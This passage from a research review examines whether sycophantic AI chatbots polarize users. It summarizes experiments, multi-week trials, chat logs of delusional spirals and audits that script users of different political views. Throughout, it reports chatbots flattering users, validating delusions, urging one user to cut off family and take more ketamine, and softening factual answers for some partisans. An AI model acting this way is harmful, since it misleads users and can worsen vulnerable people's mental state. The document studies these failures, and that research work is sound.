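These results would matter much less if the chatbots people use were far more sycophantic than the one in the experiment. So Conlon and Schwardmann sent their sixty stock opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default-style chatbot, and all 54 were less sycophantic than the version with the extra line. Sycophancy scores have risen slightly since 2024, though the rise could be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the extra line.

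This comparison covers only the first reply to a stock message, and models often give way later, when a user argues back. It also ran every model with the experiment's instructions instead of the ones companies write for their own products. Companies can change those instructions overnight, so a ten-year forecast is worth very little. The comparison is still reassuring about the models of early 2026, because the experiment seems to have used a chatbot slightly more sycophantic than most.

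### Whether users want more agreement

Companies might still make their chatbots more flattering if users wanted them to. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would act on some of these answers. On 5-point scales, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Participants chose to keep the same chatbot about 65% of the time, and did so 1.5 percentage points less often after the more sycophantic one. These differences are tiny, and none of them suggests that people want more flattery.

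Other experiments seem to contradict this. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over critical ones, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to return to an adviser who had taken their side. But those experiments compared agreement with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already agreed a good deal with one that agreed even more.

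Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four chatbots, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no added instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either agreeable chatbot significantly higher than the one with no added instructions.

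The chatbot with no instructions was quite sycophantic. In one test, it sided with a user's stated opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version and 90% for the strongly agreeable one. When a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first version and 9% for the strongly agreeable one. Users seem to lose something when a chatbot is less agreeable than usual, but gain little when it is more agreeable. However, with only about 50 people per chatbot in each study, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for extra agreement.

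Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or a challenging one, which fits this account reasonably well. Their neutral chatbot had instructions to stay impartial, which probably made it less agreeable than the chatbots people are used to. The subject of the conversation may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants talked about personal matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had money at stake, and they asked for a chatbot more often when a task was complex or had a right answer, and less often when it was a moral one. Someone splitting $1,000 mostly wants information, but may want someone to take their side after falling out with a sister. None of these experiments gave the same people both kinds of question.

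If this account is right, companies gain little by making chatbots more flattering but risk lower ratings by making them less so. The present level of sycophancy could then last for some time, so its effects matter more than those of an extreme version.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether the heaviest users are the easiest to push apart. Among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, the default-style chat narrowed the gap by 0.26 SD, compared with 0.10 SD among the rest. Weekly users also found the chats more useful, so they may have taken in more of what they read, and the result doesn't show that using chatbots protects people against sycophancy. The narrowing was 0.20 SD whether or not participants had wanted a chat, so people were not asking for a chatbot on the tasks where it would push them apart.

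### Where the result may not hold

Participants had formed their leanings only a minute before the chat, on problems most had never seen. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years already knows the other side's points, so a chatbot that mentions them may add little, and its agreement may have more influence. Conlon and Schwardmann allow that sycophancy could polarize people on questions closer to their identity. A few of their thirty tasks have some political content, such as those about inflation and the price of a carbon offset, but none covers a question that has long divided Americans by party. The narrowing was 0.07 SD in tasks with a moral side, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.16 SD in the rest, though the difference between the two could be chance.

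The setting was also unlike ordinary use. Only 14% of participants edited the stock opening message, so in most chats the chatbot began with a sentence or two written by the researchers and knew nothing else about the person. Participants could earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. Of the participants, 59% had a college degree, compared with 34% of American adults. Ten decisions in a single hour can't show what happens over months, although the narrowing was no weaker in the last five decisions than in the first five. Because the no-chat group got no advice, the result may not hold for people who would otherwise have searched the web or phoned a friend.

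### Political opinions

The political experiments by Rathje and colleagues address the worry about a divided society more directly. Two of them included a default chatbot, and the group that chatted about pets serves as the no-chat control. Iyer reports that the default chatbot did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the two experiments as showing that standard models had no effect.

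With roughly 260 people in each group, these experiments could have missed a small effect, though they do rule out a large one. Even the chatbot instructed to agree raised extremity by less than 3 points, and if the default chatbot had a third of that effect, the experiments would probably not have detected it. The default chatbot did not clearly moderate political opinions either, which differs from the result on decisions. This is roughly what one would expect if chatbots narrow differences by telling people things they don't know.

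Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested less familiar political questions on a larger scale. They recruited 4,088 Americans to discuss proposals on taxes, welfare benefits, voting rules, energy and the behavior of chatbots themselves, 65 in all. Each person talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers instructed each model only to be a discussion partner. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, as a control. The political chats lasted ten minutes on average, about three times as long as those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

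About 44% of those who discussed a proposal said the chat had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers before and after the chat differed by an average of 0.94 points on taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and by 1.30 points on chatbots. Part of that difference arises because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice, but the political chats shifted views more than the travel chats did. The six models had similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some of them much better than others.

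Participants' views did not converge after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues compared the chats with four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens takes a survey, reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions rival experts and then takes the survey again. On average, the chats and the polls moved opinion on the proposals in similar directions. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points after the polls and hardly changed after the chats, growing by 0.03 points. The spread of all participants' answers fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points in the chats.

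The rise in spread is the best evidence in these experiments that ordinary chatbots pull political opinions apart, but it is weak evidence. The rise from before the political chats to after them was statistically significant, but it was not significantly larger than the change among people who chatted about travel. If the political chats had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about 7% of the time. The gap between the parties also did not widen, so people may have moved apart within each party as much as between them.

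Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the chats did not bring the parties together as the deliberative polls did, because a chatbot agrees with its user more than a political opponent would. They did not test this, and the polls differed from the ten-minute chats in many other ways. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with different participants, who met people from the other party and spent far longer on the questions. Deliberative polls are a useful ideal, but most people who ask a chatbot about tax reform would not otherwise have attended one.

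Naveed and Fain had no control group, but their result suggests the same thing. After discussing content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics, people changed their opinions about as often whichever of the four chatbots they had used. Those who used the accuracy-first chatbot were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who used the default one. If the accuracy-first chatbot gives fairer advice, the default may leave people surer than they should be, even when it doesn't change their position.

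### Dislike of the other party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, measured affective polarization, or hostility toward the opposing camp, as well as opinions. Their experiment lacked a no-chat control group, so it can't show how chatbots affect hostility overall, but it can show whether the effect of agreement depends on who seems to be agreeing.

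Kim and colleagues asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue they cared about and write down their position. Each person then exchanged a few messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how warmly they felt toward each party from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own, and this difference averaged 47.5 at the start.

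| Chatbot | Affective polarization compared with an agreeing chatbot from one's own party |
|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points |

People who met an agreeing opponent mainly grew warmer toward the other party, by 4.3 points. People who met a disagreeing ally mainly grew colder toward their own party, by 2.3 points, so their affective polarization fell even though they felt no warmer toward opponents. The drop in affective polarization after meeting a disagreeing opponent is doubtful, since it disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who correctly identified the chatbot's position.

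Of the four chatbots, the agreeing one from the user's own party is the most like a sycophantic chatbot, and it left people the most hostile. But the experiment had no no-chat group, so this chatbot may have made people more hostile, or the others may have made them less so. The agreeing chatbot from the opposing party validated the user's view just as much and reduced hostility the most, which makes it harder to argue that agreement itself divides people. An ordinary chatbot claims no party, so its agreement may have neither effect. It would be more of a concern if it learned a user's politics and began to talk like a fellow partisan.

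In Kim and colleagues' experiment, none of the four chatbots made people's own positions more or less extreme than the others did, whereas in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues an agreeable chatbot left opinions more extreme than a critical one did. Kim and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a summary of their own statement. Most people presumably agreed strongly already, which left little room to become more extreme. The chats were also short, with at most four exchanges.

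People again preferred agreement, giving their highest satisfaction ratings to the chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. On a 5-point scale, it scored 0.28 points higher than the opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them and 0.80 points higher than the chatbot from their own party that disagreed. So people were less satisfied with the conversations that reduced hostility.

At least four weeks later, 82% of the participants answered the questions again, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The differences in hostility had disappeared. The only remaining effect was that people who had chatted with a disagreeing ally thought their own party stood further from them on the issue. If agreement from an ally does raise hostility and that effect fades as quickly, one such chat a month would not build up into a lasting divide.

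## Repeated use: trials over weeks, chat logs and case reports

Most experiments on agreeable chatbots ended minutes after the chat, though Kim and colleagues surveyed their participants again after four weeks. Ordinary users may return to the same topic days later, and the second chat could renew a fading effect or add to it. No published trial seems to have given people an agreeable chatbot for weeks and then measured their political or factual beliefs again. The nearest evidence comes from trials about personal advice, follow-up studies of chatbots that argued for a fixed view, and the chat logs of people whose beliefs went badly wrong.

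### Three weeks of personal advice

The closest trial is a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who describe it as the first longitudinal experimental evidence on sycophantic AI. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven exchanges each, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The topics centred on unwise plans, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because uncritical agreement with these could do harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Its ordinary replies leaned toward agreement, so the researchers had the model edit the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any validating language.

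Of the people with a chatbot, 84% finished all 12 sessions, and drop-out rates were about the same for all three chatbots.

After each session, participants rated how certain they felt. In the agreeable group, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, whereas it should have risen if the effects of validation built up. This group felt surer than the challenging group, but not significantly surer than the neutral one. By the end, the agreeable and neutral groups were also nearly identical (0.01 SD apart) in intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong.

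That is fairly good news, but the trial has a large gap. People chose the topic each time, so one rating might concern a friendship and the next a sleeping habit. The trial therefore can't show what happens when someone brings the same conviction to the chatbot twelve times, as a person with strong views on immigration might.

Participants did increasingly feel that the chatbot understood them, and this feeling grew fastest in the agreeable group. People in that group still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group did (0.37 points less on a 7-point scale). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others. This could indirectly entrench opinions if people who find their friends less rewarding argue with them less and so hear fewer objections,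 but the trial did not measure that.

Each conversation in the trial started with no memory of earlier ones, whereas many commercial chatbots now remember their users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory with 992 people who sought relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another a profile from a survey, and a third neither. People came to see the AI as closer and more useful as the days passed, but repetition explained this better than personalization did. This trial did not compare more and less agreeable chatbots, and it measured no political or factual beliefs. The researchers also rewrote the model's instructions to stop it from escalating the emotional content of chats, as it had sometimes done in a pilot.

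A chatbot's memory may matter more through its effect on the chatbot than on the user. According to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, researchers at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of everyday conversations with a model and found that, over long conversations, personalization often made models overly agreeable or led them to mirror the user's point of view. A trial that wipes the chatbot's memory after each session excludes this effect, so it may understate the effects of months of use.

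### Trials that measured beliefs every week

Two trials measured opinions or factual judgments over several weeks, but neither used an agreeable chatbot. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had Italian adults discuss climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks, always with the same topic and the same model. After each session, participants rated how far the chat had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments. The chatbot's first instruction, however, was to point out fallacies in the user's reasoning, and cards on the screen encouraged users to argue back. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 passed the quality checks. People who finish four such sessions are probably unusual, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. The dataset is public,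 so other researchers can check whether conviction rose or fell over the month, but the results would apply only to a chatbot that challenges its users.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then with a chatbot's help, then alone again on new items. The chatbot corrected mistakes during the conversations, and this effect may have strengthened over time. But people became steadily less accurate each week on the new items they judged alone. Repeated use can therefore change people without making them more stubborn, and these participants seem to have become less able to judge information without help.

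### How long a changed belief stays changed

Follow-up studies of persuasive chatbots give firmer numbers on how much their effects fade. The chatbots in these studies had a goal, and many argued against what the person believed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o tried to move British adults toward a preset political stance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI models, laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters persuaded people on British policy questions, and later surveyed 2,782 of those people. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared a chatbot that argued against misconceptions with a textbook passage and a neutral chat. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that argued about moral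 judgments. In the best-known study, by Costello and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and lowered their belief by about a fifth.

| Study | Subject | Time to follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of the effect |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | Political stances | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
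| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | All of the effect |
| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Misconceptions | 2 months | Belief 20 points lower than after a neutral chat |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy stances | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The effect on moral judgments grew only slightly over two weeks. The index of persuasion rose from 0.087 just after the chat to 0.158 two weeks later, but the index for the neutral chat also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two went from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 50 participants, that growth could easily be chance.

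Changes in political opinion faded most. One possible reason is that people come across news and other opinions about taxes every week, while a belief in a conspiracy theory may rest on a few claims that a good answer can discredit for longer. Facts matter in the conspiracy chats. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a chatbot that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse than the standard version, while one whose conversations were about half as long did about as well. If facts also matter when a chatbot agrees with its user, as the experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest, a chatbot that supplies evidence for the user's view may have a longer-lasting effect than one that only gives compliments, but no one has followed people up to check.

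These figures may not apply when a chatbot agrees with its users. When a chatbot argues a person out of a view, the friends and news sources that supported the view pull the person back. If the chatbot instead validates the view, those same friends may help the effect last. But the effect may be smaller to begin with, because the chatbot has less to add for someone who already agrees.

Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how far the effects of monthly chats could add up. Suppose 40% of a chat's effect is left after one month, and that this share shrinks evenly to 14% by the tenth. Just after the eleventh monthly chat, a person would have the full effect of that chat plus an average of 27% of the effect of each of the ten before it, or 3.7 times the effect of a single chat. In the example of the town's car charge, each month's chats widened the gap by 0.4 points. With this fading,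 the gap would be about 1.5 points wider after the eleventh month, compared with 4.4 if none of the effect faded. The true figure is probably somewhat below 1.5, because effects tend to fade fastest at the start and a second chat on the same question may move people less than the first, though the estimate counts them equally.

### Logs of delusional conversations

In some conversations, the user's belief plainly grew. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. About half the logs contained novel pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

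The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. The team drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot endorsing a delusion, and had a Gemini model score every message. On a sample of 560, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It labeled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic.

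The second figure needs care because one of the six codes for sycophancy covers any reply that sums up what the user has just said. Such summaries made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and an attentive friend offers them too. The 37.5% of messages that gave the user or the conversation grand importance are more worrying. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The team had no logs from people who came to no harm and excluded users without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how much more flattery these users received than anyone else.

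*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted two statistical models to the order of messages in these conversations. In the first, only the user influenced the chatbot, and in the second, they influenced each other. The second model fitted much better, which means that delusional messages from the chatbot helped to predict later ones from the user. That is some evidence of a feedback loop, though a change of topic could also have made delusional messages more frequent on both sides.

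Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals, and found that the models still showed behaviors typical of these spirals.

### How common distorted beliefs are

A collection of harmed users can't show how often chatbots distort beliefs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such distortion in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on several scales, including "reality distortion potential", the risk that a chat leaves its user with false beliefs.

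| Grade | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters, or lets a minor factual error stand |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion, or gives fabricated information |

The model gave the severe grade to 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having taken on a distorted belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale, and some "severe" cases may be moderate ones.

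Sharma and colleagues multiply the 0.076% rate by an assumed 100 million chatbot conversations a day. If other chatbots behave as Claude did that week, this suggests that 76,000 conversations a day contain replies that could badly mislead someone, which is a good reason for companies to fix the problem.

A small number of heavy users could account for a large share of the 76,000, since the 19 users whom Moore and colleagues studied had 4,761 conversations, about 250 each. The figure also doesn't measure changed beliefs, because the grade describes the chatbot's replies, and a user may ignore an invented fact. The calculation leaves out what the users would have believed without a chatbot. Unrelated delusions also don't divide people into opposing groups, and neither do private quarrels.

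The severe grade is probably the wrong one to watch for hardened opinion, because a chatbot that warmly agrees with a landlord about rent control would get a mild or perhaps a moderate grade. The study reports moderate and severe cases together by subject. These include chats in which users hand over moral judgments or personal decisions, as well as those that distort facts. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software. Society and culture comes closest to public questions, but the researchers did not separate political opinions from the rest of that category.

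Distortion tended to grow within single conversations. In most of the patterns that the researchers found among moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, users sought confirmation, received it, and built something more elaborate on it. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than other chats. Among rated conversations, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

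### What case reports can and cannot show

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) uses the more careful term "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside intensive chatbot use. Most reported cases involve delusions, with few hallucinations. They typically start with everyday use, and the person gradually comes to believe that they have a spiritual mission, that the AI is conscious, or that the chatbot loves them back.

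*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a mathematical modelling paper, recounts one of the best-known cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, used a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks came to believe that he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. A single case like this proves little about causes. Ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the drug or without the chatbot.

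Larger collections have the same weakness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports, about half of them from the affected people themselves. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59 of the reports and challenged them in 3, but people who blame a chatbot are more likely to send in a report and to remember its validation. Lost sleep appeared in 29 reports, and it can be an early sign of psychosis as well as a result of chatting all night. Au Yeung and colleagues conclude that a causal link remains unproven, and that existing diagnoses may already cover AI use as something that triggers or prolongs an illness.

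The number of people at risk is equally unclear. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. No outsider has checked the estimate, and some of those people would have been unwell without using ChatGPT.

Even a reliable count of severe cases would be weak evidence about small shifts in everyone else's beliefs. The beliefs in the 185 reports were mostly personal. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 32% of reports and persecutory beliefs in 22%, while conspiracy theories appeared in 9%. The people affected may also differ from other users in sleep, isolation or vulnerability to illness, so their experience may not be a more extreme version of what happens to everyone.

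Small shifts among many users can widen a society's divisions more than large shifts among a few. If one user in 10,000 spirals and moves 50 points on a 100-point opinion scale while nobody else moves, the average shifts by 0.005 points, which no poll could detect. If instead nobody spirals but every user moves one point further toward their own side, psychiatrists and journalists would have no cases to report, yet the gap between the two camps would widen by two points.

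## Audits of what chatbots tell users of different political views

If chatbots moved every user one point toward that user's own side, no single user could tell, because each person sees only their own replies. To find such differences, researchers run audits. They script users with different political views, have each ask a public chatbot the same questions, and compare the replies. The method resembles studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names and count the callbacks. An audit varies the user, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models by how far a first reply favored whichever leaning the user stated.

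Sycophancy can divide a society only if the chatbots people use validate opposing opinions on public questions. An audit measures what chatbots write, so it can show whether they do this but not whether anyone's opinion changed. Two audits published in March 2026 seemed to give opposite answers.

### Simulated partisans

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the users. The researchers instructed it to be one of five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, with a cranky, curious or warm tone. The characters argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations of character and tone 100 times.

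The chatbots converged toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. That figure probably overstates sycophancy. The simulated users were language models with instructions to win the chatbot over. They reported whether they had succeeded by ending the chat with one of two code words, and they may have been quick to report success. Some of their positions were also mild enough that a chatbot could agree without going beyond the evidence. For example, the right-wing activist believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal believed that medical professionals should judge vaccine safety.

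The answers to the factual questions that followed each conversation are more informative. One question asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT flatly denied it in more than 85% of its replies to centrist and liberal users, but in only 60% to 70% of its replies to the right-wing activist. The softer replies typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigators had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT gave nearly everyone the same firm no, and its account of the causes of global warming did not depend on the user's politics either.

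The chatbots also recommended different reading. Grok suggested books by the economist Thomas Piketty only to the progressive character, while books by the conservative writers Ann Coulter and Douglas Murray went almost entirely to the two conservative characters. This could matter more than agreement, because in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts shifted opinions and praise did not. But someone who has just spent ten messages attacking corporate power may well want to read Piketty, and a good bookseller would also suggest him.

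Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people do. The ChatGPT model they tested was the older GPT-4o.

### The same pattern in real conversations

To see whether ordinary users get similar treatment, the team used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations from a free ChatGPT service whose users had agreed to share their chats. The researchers found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative, so they looked at vocabulary instead. They listed 60 pairs of terms that Americans on the left and right use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". A user who chose only the conservative terms scored +1, and one who chose only the liberal terms scored −1. The researchers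 scored ChatGPT's replies in the same way and left out chats in which the user had asked for a particular political slant.

Across 7,674 political conversations, users who scored one point higher received replies that scored 0.32 points higher on average. The difference was also 0.32 points among conversations on the same topic, and 0.42 among different conversations by the same person.

This is useful evidence that the pattern exists outside simulations, but the method measures word choice rather than positions. It would score the reply "there is little evidence of voter fraud" as conservative because the reply uses a conservative term, even though it rejects the conservative claim. The chats also date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era.

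### The case that chatbots moderate

The Financial Times published a much more hopeful analysis in the same month, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, by its data journalist John Burn-Murdoch. He reported that all the major chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek toward the centre-left. Even when the chatbots had information about users' political leanings, they nudged hardliners on both sides toward the middle.

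According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss them with simulated users. Half the users gave no sign of their politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users with chatbots using polling on which chatbots each party's voters prefer.

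The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch criticised this method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch estimated where a user would end up by averaging the user's starting opinion with the chatbot's reply, weighting the reply at 20%. Rosen-Birch objects that the weight came from research on chatbots told to persuade, which most are not, and that a language model playing a voter may not shift its stated opinions as a real voter would. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair, since half the simulated users revealed their leanings and the pull toward the middle remained.

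The choice of 20% changes the size of the effect but not its direction. If a user stands at 80 on a 100-point scale and the reply stands at 60, a weight of 20% moves the user to 76 and a weight of 5% moves them to 79, both closer to the middle. The bigger assumption is that people move toward the reply at all. The user might mainly notice that the chatbot is on their side and move to 82, which averaging rules out.

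A user at the end of the scale can't receive a more extreme reply, so any variation in the replies will look like moderation. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, adds that the survey questions emphasize differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" end corresponds roughly to Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the apparent moderation nudges users away from the Democratic mainstream.

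### How both findings can be true

Both audits could be right about the replies, because they make different comparisons. Bisbee and colleagues compared the replies that different users received, while Burn-Murdoch compared each reply with the political views of the user who received it.

Political positions can be placed on a line from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right). If a user's position is u, the position of the chatbot's reply can be modeled as a + b × u. Here a is the chatbot's own lean, meaning the position of its reply to a user exactly in the middle, and b measures how much of the user's position carries over into the reply.

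A chatbot with no lean (a = 0) and b = 0.6 gives a user at +3 a reply at +1.8 and a user at −3 a reply at −1.8. The replies are 3.6 points apart, but each is 1.2 points closer to the middle than the user reading it. The table shows the results for other values of b.

| b | Reply to user at +3 | Reply to user at −3 | Gap between replies | Reply compared with its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Less extreme |
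| 0.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 | Less extreme |
| 1 | +3 | −3 | 6 | Equally extreme |
| 1.2 | +3.6 | −3.6 | 7.2 | More extreme |

The political slant of a chatbot's reply can be modeled as a + b × the user's view, where a is the chatbot's own lean and b is how strongly the reply follows the user's view. If a is 0, any b above 0 gives users of different views different replies, and any b between 0 and 1 gives each user a reply milder than their own view. The analysis of WildChat estimated this kind of formula for vocabulary only, and found a b of 0.32 and an a of almost zero.

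If the chatbot also leans left, with a at −0.4 and b still at 0.6, a user at +3 gets a reply at +1.4 and a user at −3 gets one at −2.2, so both replies are still milder than the users' own views. But a user at 0 gets −0.4, and a mildly left-wing user at −0.5 gets −0.7, which is further left than they started. Each reply is closer to −1 than the user is, except that a user already at −1 gets a reply at −1. Burn-Murdoch reports this pattern for GPT, with a slight push to the left for most people and a moderating pull for those on the far left.

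The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A newspaper prints the same text for every reader, so its b is 0, and two people who give up the same newspaper for this chatbot will start to read different things. A partisan friend may have a b above 1. It also matters whether users move toward a milder reply or take it as support, and mathematical models of users and chatbots differ on this.

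### How closely newer chatbots follow their users

The most careful audit so far, Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), covers more recent models. It used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, 50 for each combination of system, topic and type of user. In the conversations on abortion, the user chatted for seven turns, revealing a view along the way, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Two models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

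Audits usually count a reply that sets out both sides as a centrist opinion. Timoneda counted it as a refusal to take a position and found that such refusals were the most common answer.

| System | Share of answers with no position | Average position when it took one, lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
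| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Five of the six systems did not endorse the views of most users who asked directly. The exception was GPT-5.5, a model from the maker of the most widely used chatbot. Its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users, meaning legal in nearly all cases, and 4.82 for strongly conservative users, a middle-ground position.

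These answers fit the formula reasonably well. If the strongest conservative is at −5 and the strongest liberal at +5, the replies are at −0.18 and +3.40, which gives a b of about 0.36 and a lean of about 1.6 points toward legal abortion. GPT-5.5 thus told the two users quite different things but was more moderate than either. The estimate assumes that the scripted users were at the ends of the scale. If they were less extreme, b would be higher.

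DeepSeek rarely answered, but its answers came much closer to matching users' views. Strongly conservative users got answers near 0 and everyone else got liberal ones, though there were too few answers to support much of a conclusion. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and at most 5% of its answers to anyone else, a difference that a study of average positions would miss.

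DeepSeek and Mistral mostly declined to answer the direct question at the end of the conversation, but their replies to the user's earlier remarks had already moved further toward the user's views with each one. By the last remark, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot never ask it directly for a verdict, so these replies may be closer than the refusals to what they see.

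Timoneda also asked about pineapple on pizza, and all six systems followed the user's taste, including those that held back on abortion. On climate change, four of the six gave nearly identical answers to skeptics and to people who accepted the science. Grok's answers changed the most. It scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it knew nothing about the user, but 6.78 with strong skeptics. All six condemned Nazism as firmly to a user sympathetic to it as to a neutral one. Developers can evidently keep b close to zero on a topic when they want to.

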